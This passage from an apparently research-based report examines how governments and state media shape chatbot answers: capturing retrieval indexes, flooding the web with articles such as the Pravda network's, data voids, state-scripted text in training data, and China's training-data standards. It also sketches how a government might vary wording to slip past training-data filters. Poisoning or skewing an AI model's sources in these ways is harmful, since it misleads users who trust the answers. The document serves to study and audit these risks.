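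The models also assume that the listener's knowledge of the situation doesn't depend on whoever is trying to persuade them. Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman has more data, the regulator knows that the owner and the residents disagree, and the judge knows how the prosecutor works. A user who asks a chatbot whether its sources leave anything out may get an answer drawn from those same sources.

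## Why do correct citations not protect an answer?

Readers can check citations to find out whether a model invented a fact or misread a document. This check will not reveal that a controller has changed which documents the model could find, because the citations will still be accurate.

### One question, two indexes

Take an invented town, Varnholt, where a lead smelter reopened two years ago. A resident asks a chatbot whether the tap water near the smelter is safe to drink. Four documents bear on the question, and all of them are accurate:

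- The water company's annual report gives an average of 4 micrograms of lead per litre across the town. The legal limit is 10.
- A ministry press release states that water leaving all three treatment plants meets the limit.
- A university study tested 60 homes near the smelter and found 21 above the limit.
- A newspaper article reports that the local hospital has found raised lead levels in children's blood.

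The ministry wants people to believe that the water is safe. A grounded system produces its answer in several steps, and the ministry could interfere at any of them without falsifying a citation.

The operator, or a search company it relies on, first builds the index, which stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the ministry can have the study and the newspaper article removed, the model will never receive them. Sometimes sources are missing even though nobody removed them. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind (2026) points out that many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state outlets are free and open. She cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles.

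A controller can also add documents in bulk. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Kremlin-aligned news, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to investigations cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model.

When the resident asks the question, the system turns it into numbers too and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest, which favours passages worded like the question. If the ministry published a page called "Is the tap water near the Varnholt smelter safe?", it would probably match better than a university paper on "lead exposure in a peri-industrial distribution network". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how false stories that repeat the same distinctive terms across fringe websites can end up in chatbot answers when little else exists on the subject.

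The system usually retrieves more passages than the model will read, so it ranks them and gives the model only the top few. If the operator gives official sources priority on health questions, the press release and the annual report will rank first, followed by news sites that reprinted them.

Then the model writes its answer. Even if the university study has reached this stage, the operator can instruct the model to lead with the ministry's findings and mention others only if there is room.

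If ten news sites reprint a press release, a model can cite ten pages for a claim that has one source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the number of links per answer ranged from 1.3 for GPT-4o-mini to 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. How often a model cited sources did not predict how accurate it was or how well the sources supported its answers.

Finally, a person or another program may check whether each cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Here are the answers the resident might get:

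| Index | Answer | Do the sources support every claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Water leaves the treatment plants within the legal limit, and the town's average is 4 micrograms per litre. But a university study found 21 of 60 homes near the smelter above the limit of 10. | Yes |
| Captured | Water from all three treatment plants meets the legal limit for lead. The town's average is 4 micrograms per litre, well below the limit of 10. | Yes |

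Everything in the captured answer is true, and the resident will probably conclude that the water is safe. The support check covers only the claims in the answer, so it does not detect that the answer leaves out 21 homes.

### What a support check measures

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave this check a formal definition, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources. Suppose a system makes a statement s at time t and cites P, which is some part of a corpus K. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

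"According to P, s"

Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, because a listener can work out his age even though the paragraph doesn't give it. A chatbot might say only "he was 25 years old", so the checker first has to expand this into a full statement that names Harrison and the album.

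If somebody changes the year of birth in the paragraph to 1933, the true statement that Harrison was 25 fails the test and the false statement that he was 35 passes. The definition requires only that a statement agree with the paragraph, even if the paragraph is wrong.

Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources out of scope and avoid absolute judgements about whether statements are factual. They say that anyone who wants such judgements would also need a separate measure of source quality. That limit is reasonable when the aim is to catch models that make things up. But it is a mistake to treat a high attribution score as a measure of accuracy, and developers who use such scores as training rewards risk building that mistake into the model.

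In the earlier formula, A = (a − b)(2r − 1), a support check can improve a − b but doesn't affect the agreement rate r.

Real news coverage can produce the same result without any forged dates. Li and colleagues extracted statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media about a clash in the Kerch Strait in November 2018. A Russian outlet reported that Ukrainian vessels had illegally crossed Russia's maritime border, while a Ukrainian outlet reported that Russian border ships had fired on three Ukrainian vessels and seized them. Two models that each had only one of these accounts could both cite their source correctly and leave their readers with very different ideas of what happened.

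### An experiment with state media

Li and colleagues also tested how much the choice of sources changes a model's answers, using the state media articles they had collected from web crawls. They took 720 questions about 251 disputed territories from an existing test. The questions ask which claimant a territory belongs to, and they come in English and the claimants' languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian for Crimea.

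For each question, the system retrieved the closest articles and gave them to one of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B or Llama 3.1 8B. The articles were either in English, and so mostly aimed at foreigners, or in the country's own language. They came either from only the country whose language the question was in or from a pool of all the claimants' media. With four models, this gives 16 settings, which the researchers compared with the same models answering without documents and with eight settings that used Wikipedia.

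They scored the answers on three measures. They define factuality as how often the English answer agrees with Wikipedia. Consistency is how often answers to the same question in different languages agree with each other. Geopolitical bias is how much more often the model agrees with Wikipedia in the language of the country that holds the territory than in the other claimants' languages. If the figures were 80% and 40%, for example, the bias would be 100%.

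| Documents retrieved | Settings | Agreement with Wikipedia rose | No clear change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Answers differed most between languages when the system retrieved only one country's English-language articles. The bias then rose above 100% for Llama and Command-R. So a system asked a question in Arabic would, on average, give a more partisan answer after reading an Arab state's English-language news than after reading the same state's news in Arabic. Li and colleagues suspect that the English articles are more polarising and that models adopt positions from English text more readily, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

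Pooling the rivals' media made every model's answers more consistent and less biased, whichever language the articles were in. But it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, particularly with articles in the countries' own languages. A user who got the same answer to a question in two languages might take this as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same pool.

This result does not contradict Lipman and Seppi's theorem, in which a listener can reach the truth by hearing parties with opposed interests, because the theorem relies on those parties being able to disprove each other's false claims. When two governments each assert a right to an island, neither has disproved the other's claim. A pool of sources can also contain far more material from one side than the other. When the researchers compared English-language articles from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled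 outlets, they had 215,984 from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian.

The experiment has several limits. It used models from 2024, one of them very small by current standards, to match an earlier study. Newer models are left to later work. The articles came from both independent public broadcasters and state-controlled outlets, so the results do not isolate the effect of state control.

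The largest problem is that Wikipedia is the answer key, which favours a system that retrieves from Wikipedia, much as the captured base in the worked example scored 95% when graded against itself. Asking who a territory belongs to is also a poor test of fact. Russian media stress who actually holds Crimea and Ukrainian media stress who holds it under international law, so a model's answer could change just because its interpretation of "belongs to" changed.

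The experiment is therefore good evidence that a country's media can shift answers towards that country's claims. It is much weaker evidence that the answers became less true, because that conclusion depends on how much one trusts Wikipedia on borders.

### How often do chatbots cite state media?

Li and colleagues put the state media into the index themselves. Other researchers have asked commercial chatbots questions and examined the links to find out whether the chatbots cite such outlets in ordinary use.

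The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that works on national security and foreign policy, reported that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of the chatbot responses it tested. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, Siskind and her colleagues put about 180 questions to each of ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. The questions concerned the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. Each one ended with an instruction to cite sources, and the researchers started a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

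Only about a third of the questions were neutral. The rest deliberately favoured one side, to test whether the wording changed which sources appeared. One asked what territory Russia had "liberated" in the past month, and a chatbot that searches for those words is likely to find Russian media. The neutral questions are more informative. Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government largely funds, appeared for 70% of those on Gaza and 30% of those on Taiwan. Pravda and the Russian news agency TASS appeared for 20% of those on Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures in that war, although an ordinary Google search for the same words returned no Pravda page in the first 100 results.

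The memo's percentages are hard to compare because they seem to measure different things. According to the memo, the chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time, with 228 citations in total. Three chatbots answering about 180 questions each would give about 540 answers, so the 228 citations could appear in at most 42% of them. The 52% is therefore probably the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera. If the 57% is also a share of questions, the share of individual answers that cited state-aligned media was lower.

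The institute's standpoint also affects the count. Its own regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned, and the memo presents the problem as a threat to the United States from its adversaries. The list includes Chinese embassies, the Kremlin's website, the *South China Morning Post* and Singapore's Channel News Asia. It leaves out Congress.gov, a US government website that was the second most cited source after Wikipedia. Someone worried about governments in general would have counted official pages from both sides. The 2025 labels in the data Li and colleagues used classify Voice of America, which the US government funds, as state-controlled.

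An answer can cite a source without endorsing it. One of the neutral questions asked for Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, and the Kremlin is the right source for those.

Siskind acknowledges other weaknesses. The companies updated their chatbots during the six weeks, and Claude began to cite "general knowledge" for some answers instead of a source. The results also depended on how the researchers accessed the models. When they repeated the work through the interface that programmers use, Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the questions on Gaza instead of 70%, and Pravda appeared about a fifth as often. She could not explain the gap, but it means that automated audits, which mostly use the programmers' interface, may miss much of what ordinary users see.

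She also worries about what happens when users check the links. ChatGPT told the researchers that more than 50% of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control, and cited an Al Jazeera article with a headline figure of 70%. She calls this a serious factual divergence. That seems too strong, since 70% is more than 50% and the article counted "no-go zones", which may not be the same as areas under Israeli control. But she is right that people who follow the usual advice and click on the sources may end up reading a government's full case, which the chatbot had toned down.

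The chatbots also could not reliably identify state-aligned sources. When the researchers gave Claude the list of cited outlets and asked which were state-aligned, it missed Iran's Press TV and named Cuba's state news agency, which was not on the list.

### Audits that found less

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, claimed that chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less cause for alarm. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

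On 22 April 2025, they ran their own audit of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They put 13 English questions to each chatbot from Manchester and from Bern, asking each one four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of those 34 answers used a Pravda link to support disinformation. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

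This does not contradict the institute's 57%, because the two audits measured different things. Siskind counted every citation of an outlet on a long list, whatever the chatbot used it for. Alyukov and colleagues counted support for particular false claims and links to a single network. A chatbot could therefore cite state media often and still rarely repeat a known falsehood.

The audit by Alyukov and colleagues is small, and some of its questions were about stories that reputable outlets had already debunked, which should make them easier for a chatbot to answer correctly. They also explain in an appendix that the audit left it to the chatbots whether to search the web, so some answers may have come from the model's memory instead of search results.

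All 34 Pravda links came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a data void, a subject on which reputable sources have published little, rather than a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A controller with millions of pages gains little on subjects that every newspaper covers, but it may be the only publisher on a neglected one. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states deliberately target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose. A government that drives out a region's independent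 reporters would create one even if it never considered chatbots.

A much larger comparison also found little sign of a general preference for state media, at least in English. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared news sites' share of citations from five AI systems with their share of traffic. A ratio below 1 means that a system cited state-controlled outlets less than their traffic would predict. The median ratio in English across 26 countries ranged from 0.50 for Copilot to 0.99 for Grok.

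When people asked questions in a country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations that went to that country's news sites, compared with 6.0% when people asked in English. Most of the difference came from Russia and China. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did.

Carragher reports that in these native-language answers the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. But they cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic (1.01 times their share) and commercial outlets at only 0.61 times theirs, so the gap comes from citing commercial news too little. Blocked crawlers and paywalls could explain this, though Carragher didn't test it. The native-language figures rest on only 2,961 citations in 16 countries,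 and Carragher describes statistical claims from that dataset as difficult to defend.

The same study found that any two of the AI systems agreed on which outlets to cite considerably more than their shared tendency to follow traffic would explain. The median correlation between two systems was 0.65, compared with the roughly 0.26 expected if traffic were all they had in common. They may draw on overlapping indexes, or just favour the same kinds of page. Either way, the overlap bears on how much it takes to silence the press, and a user who checks one chatbot against another gets less of a second opinion than it seems.

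All these audits check the citations for particular outlets, so they can detect only what a controller has added. In Varnholt, the chatbot cited the water company and the ministry, both proper sources for a question about tap water. An auditor would notice that the university study was missing only if they already knew about it.

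## How much state-controlled text do models learn from?

A chatbot that answers without searching the web may give no links, which leaves an auditor with no sources to check. The answer then comes from what the model learned in training, mostly from web pages that its developer collected. An operator can add an important study that is missing from a retrieval index, but it is hard to remove what a trained model learned from one source without making the model worse.

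*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced government-written text into training data and looked for its effects on models' answers. Five of its six studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as articles. Earlier research had identified 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed from such scripts between 2012 and 2022. Waight, Yang and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call all of this "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they oppose.

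### Official text in a training corpus

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million documents. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the official articles and counted a match if the similarity reached 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that in 86% of them, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 95%.

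About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the project's website, reports the highest share for pages on plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. Some of those matches may be ordinary reporting, since almost any article on a plenum is likely to quote the official communiqué.

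Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still have let in most of the matches. The ten sites with the most matches included the central government's, but also a biotechnology company's, a machine manufacturer's and a fiction-reading site. Most of the matching pages mixed official passages with other material rather than being reprints. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet.

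They also compare the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, a ratio of about 41. This overstates the difference, because it counts official text copied to any site but Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, and the ratio fell to about 12. That is still a lot, given that the two collections they searched for were similar in size.

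### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX shows what a developer would get from the Chinese web, but commercial developers might filter out the official text. To check, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could recite it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the official articles from other Chinese pages, and 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if less than about 40% of the model's ending would have to change to match the original.

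Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One official phrase reproduced word for word begins with the guidance of Xi Jinping Thought and goes on to mention the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". The ordinary phrases included the disclaimer that Chinese websites print when they republish someone else's article.

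These rates do not measure how much official text the models were trained on, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and are much more likely to memorise phrases that are repeated. A model could also have learned a party slogan from a page that quoted it to mock it. The study partly addressed this by testing three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts, and found that models could reproduce some of those too.

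*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's website, repeats the phrase test on newer models and reports higher rates for newer and larger ones. Larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase does not mean that developers are using more official text.

### Why the comparison texts matter

None of this shows that official text changes a model's answers. The ideal test would be to train a large model twice, with and without the official text, but that would be extremely expensive. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on additional Chinese text.

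The researchers trained one copy of the model on scripted news. They trained a second on a random sample of other Chinese web pages from CulturaX, to check whether any Chinese text would make a model friendlier to the Chinese government, perhaps because people who write in Chinese tend to be friendlier to it. But those pages were mostly about other things, and any news about party congresses might have had the same effect as scripted news. So they trained a third copy on newspaper articles that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.

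All three copies then received the same training in English to make them answer questions. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A copy that had not changed would win half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy won almost 80% of the time. The other two also became more favourable, but by less. The answers to the question of whether China is an autocracy give an idea of the size of the change:

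| Additional training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 random Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, a democratic country |

The gap between the scripted and unscripted articles is the most informative result, because the two sets cover similar events. But the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap shows the effect of scripting and probably understates the effect of state control as a whole. Measuring that larger effect would require training a fourth copy on independent Chinese-language reporting of the same events.

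The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The model was trained on the official articles last, and later training text tends to influence a model more. It also had little other Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles what companies do, and they present the result as a plausible mechanism.

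Some support comes from models whose full training data is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions that documents took on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the positions of three models trained on them. The two were closely correlated (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and most of the models already showed this link before developers trained them to hold conversations.

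This is again a correlation, and it concerns left- and right-wing politics in mostly English text. A dataset can also be slanted without anyone controlling it. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined, and they do not suggest that anyone arranged this.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question. In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to some extent answers in English. If commercial models have learned from official Chinese text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when people ask about it in Chinese.

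Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time when it was something else, about what guessing would produce.

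They then used models as judges to make more comparisons. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. There was no clear pattern for questions about the United States and Britain, but several of the models showed one for Russia and North Korea, as one would expect if they had learned from media that treat those governments as friends. OpenAI's models judged other OpenAI models and Claude judged Claude, but a correction based on human ratings changed the results little.

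The pattern also held for real people's questions about Xi or the party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, about half of the political requests were for help writing school essays or work documents. Some of the slant may therefore end up in new texts with no sign of its source.

A difference between a model's answers in two languages does not show which answer is closer to the truth. English-language coverage of China has its own slants, and the judges rated how favourable an answer was, not whether it was accurate. These studies therefore do not directly measure the agreement rate, the share of questions on which the official position is true. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the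 same way. A ministry's own schedule is the right answer to a question about what the ministry recommends, so the influence would make the model more accurate on such questions.

Governments can also influence a model by means other than its training data. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built under Chinese regulation, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. Because the gap appears in both languages, it suggests direct control of the developer, or at least something other than indirect influence through the Chinese-language web.

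### Thirty-seven other countries

If the explanation is right, something similar should happen wherever a government controls the press and most speakers of the national language live in the country. Waight and colleagues tested this on 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. China and Russia are not among them, so the cases were new. They put about 134 questions per country to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the countries' scores on the World Press Freedom Index.

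Answers in the national language tended to favour the government more in countries where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

Turkmenistan and Norway differ in much more than press freedom, though. For example, models handle Turkmen less well than Norwegian, and a judge could mistake a vague answer in poor Turkmen for politeness to the government. To check for such problems, the researchers asked models about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern disappeared, which suggests it isn't a general effect of the language.

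Other explanations are harder to exclude. People who fear the police may praise the government online without having read any state media, and a model would learn from that praise too. Part of the gap may also come from countries with freer media, where newspapers that compete for readers tend to print more bad news. The result fits the theory but is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues rely on the China studies for the mechanism.

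These audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same relationship in a later version with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, so newer training methods had not removed it, at least in that model.

### What happens when independent publishers leave

Li and colleagues, whose retrieval experiment appeared in the previous section, also counted state media in training data. They define state media as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including both the BBC and Russia's RT. They divided the outlets into "independent" and "controlled" using ratings from a database called State Media Monitor, then searched for the outlets' web addresses in FineWeb, an open training dataset based on Common Crawl.

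In English, the controlled share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two main steps. The first came in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In the second, the controlled share rose from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% by May 2024 and 93% by mid-2025, mainly because the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

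The likely cause is that independent publishers blocked web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for archives such as Common Crawl. Li and colleagues infer this from the page counts and did not check each publisher's settings. Publishers that depend on subscriptions or advertising have reason to keep their articles from AI companies, and some are suing over them, whereas governments fund state outlets to reach people.

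When independent outlets block a crawler, the controlled share of the pages it collects can rise sharply even if controlled outlets publish nothing new. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crawl contains 60 pages from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones. If blocking leaves only five of the independent pages, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92%.

The rise to 93% sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of any kind make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Multiplying that figure by the controlled and independent shares gives a better idea of what changed:

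| Crawl | State media, of all English pages | Controlled, of state media | Controlled, of all pages | Independent, of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied a smaller share of the English data in 2025 than in 2017, and only slightly more than in 2013. Independent public broadcasters almost disappeared from the data. The count includes some private outlets that governments control but no independent private newspapers, so it doesn't measure how much independent journalism remains overall.

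The labels are also a problem, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 the database reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled, so an article that Voice of America published in 2014 counts as controlled. That agency accounts for about 9.2 million of the English pages, more than all of Russia's outlets together. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises a lot, from 33% to 82%. The starting point is also a little arbitrary, since the share was 39% in the first crawl but 27% in the next.

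Pages from controlled outlets are not always political. One of the samples that Li and colleagues print, from a South African site, is about a new album by the Afrobeats singer Davido.

State media supply a larger share of the text in small languages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of the dataset, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and most of those pages come from controlled outlets. The share is nearly as high in Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), where all of it comes from independent broadcasters. A high share therefore shows only that a model depends on a few publishers for its knowledge of a language, and whether that harms its answers depends on who those publishers are.

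For Chinese, the figure is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different datasets and methods. Li's team counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team searched for official wording anywhere. If official text spreads in other languages as it does in Chinese, counts of web addresses will miss much of it.

### Did anybody intend this?

Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Governments shaped their media to persuade people, and developers later trained models on the result. The dates support this view. Chinese newspapers were printing scripted articles in 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT, and the jump in controlled English pages in 2016 also came too early to have been aimed at chatbots.

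The word "capture" therefore applies to only part of this chain. A newspaper that prints what the Publicity Department sends is captured, because the article would stay the same if the facts changed. The Chinese government supplies a good deal of the political text in CulturaX, but it doesn't run the dataset or choose what goes into it. Other people's decisions about crawling and blocking determine how much weight the government's text gets. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for cases of intent and action, so on this evidence they would probably not call the dataset captured.

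To prove intent, an investigator would have to show that a government changed what it published because of AI training. The clearest evidence would be an internal order or a contract. Without one, the investigator could look for official sites that admit AI companies' crawlers but block others, or for outlets that publish many articles in languages in which they have hardly any readers. A government that offers official datasets to developers has at least shown that it wants models to learn from them.

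A government's reaction to a filter could also show whether it is writing for AI models. Suppose several large developers announced that they would remove text matching the scripts from their training data. A government writing only for newspaper readers would have no reason to respond. If the official wording soon began to vary from site to site, just enough to fall below the matching threshold, the change would be hard to explain except as an attempt to get past the filter.

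Waight and colleagues worry that their findings give governments a reason to try to influence models. They expect influence to be strongest for an institution that publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. A government that controls its country's press can order outlets to publish more and repeat the same phrases, and it can reduce the amount of other text in its language by closing independent outlets.

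## Which governments supply or prescribe reference material for AI?

China's scripted news probably reached AI models by accident, but the Chinese government has since begun to influence training data on purpose. It publishes datasets for developers, sets rules on which sources they may use, and has built its own model on selected official texts. China is the clearest example, though other governments have some of the same powers.

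### Why China wants its own data

Early chatbots did handle questions about China poorly. When ChatGPT was new, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested it with questions in Chinese. It described the basketball player Yao Ming as a woman and confused two classic novels from different centuries. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (New York Times, August 2026) that the researchers also had political complaints, writing that ChatGPT made many biased comments about China and "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions".

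Better Chinese text would correct the mistake about Yao Ming, which would benefit Chinese speakers of any political view. But a more accurate model would still face the complaint about political questions, which it can satisfy only by answering fewer of them.

The government also has cultural and economic reasons. Most training text is in English and reflects what China regards as a Western way of thinking, including on human rights and Taiwan. Chinese companies struggle to find enough useful data because government departments and firms don't share theirs. Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Pierson and Wang that solving this problem at home was China's top priority.

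### Rules on acceptable sources

In April 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its standards agency issued two national standards for generative AI, which took effect that November. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers the data developers use to train models. The other standard covers chatbots and similar services as a whole. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

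Under both standards, a developer must assess a sample from each source before collecting data. If the share of "illegal and unhealthy information" in the sample "exceeds 5 percent, data shall not be collected from that data source". The developer samples the source again after collection and may not train on it if it fails. The developer then filters all the data that passes, and can combine keywords, software classifiers and human checks to do so.

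| What the developer or inspector checks | What the data standard requires |
|---|---|
| Each source | No more than 5% illegal and unhealthy content |
| Number of sources for each type of data, such as text in one language | Several, each supplying at least 1% |
| Foreign data in a training batch | A "reasonable" proportion of domestic data alongside it |
| At least 4,000 random items, checked by hand | At least 96% free of risky content |
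| At least 10% of all the data, checked by software | At least 98% free of risky content |
| Truthfulness of the data | An assessment, with no pass mark |
| Data that an attacker has poisoned | A check is recommended but optional |

"Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to a list of 29 kinds of content. Many, such as pornography, the promotion of terrorism, discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be unwelcome in any country's training data. Others are listed to protect the state, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that undermines national unity or harms the national image.

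The companion standard lists two further risks for sensitive services such as medical advice: content grossly at odds with scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and content too unreliable to help the user. Neither counts towards the 5%, so a source could be wrong about most things and still pass, as long as its errors were not also harmful or politically unwelcome. But an accurate report that damages the national image can count against the source that published it.

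The data standard tells developers to assess whether their data is truthful, but an inspector only has to confirm that they made the assessment. The rules are stricter for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model for particular tasks. At that stage, developers must look for errors and, in specialised fields, also for fabricated or misleading claims.

A hypothetical regional newspaper has 1,000 articles online. Most are about football, weather and local business, but 60 are about corrupt officials, and the developer's checkers decide that these harm the national image. That is 6%, above the 5% limit, so the developer has to reject all 1,000 articles. If there were only 40 such articles, the newspaper would pass, but the filter should then remove those 40. The corruption stories are excluded in both cases, and the limit affects only whether the other articles are excluded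 too.

The result also depends on what the developer counts as a source, which can be a website, a supplier or an entire open dataset. If the same newspaper is part of a dataset with a million harmless pages, the dataset passes easily and the football reports are kept.

The 1% rule could have a larger effect. On a strict reading, no developer could use more than 100 sources of Chinese text, so a small newspaper could be included only as part of a bigger collection. Whoever compiled those collections would then do much of the selecting. The instructions for inspectors suggest a looser reading, in which the 1% applies to each kind of source, such as websites or other organisations.

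The rule on foreign data affects how much weight a source gets. Under the companion standard, "training data from domestic and foreign sources shall be reasonably combined", but neither standard defines a reasonable proportion. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A developer who trains on a Taiwanese newspaper therefore has to add text from the mainland, even though both are in Chinese.

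### How strict are the rules in practice?

Both standards are officially recommendations. But the companion standard is meant to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has a strong reason to comply. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped write both standards, and DeepSeek helped write the companion.

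The final data standard has more rules on sources than the draft did. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft, includes the 96% and 98% checks but neither the 5% limit nor the rule on foreign data. An older, non-binding industry standard already had the 5% limit, according to Colville's early 2025 newsletter issue *_China_Chatbot_15*.

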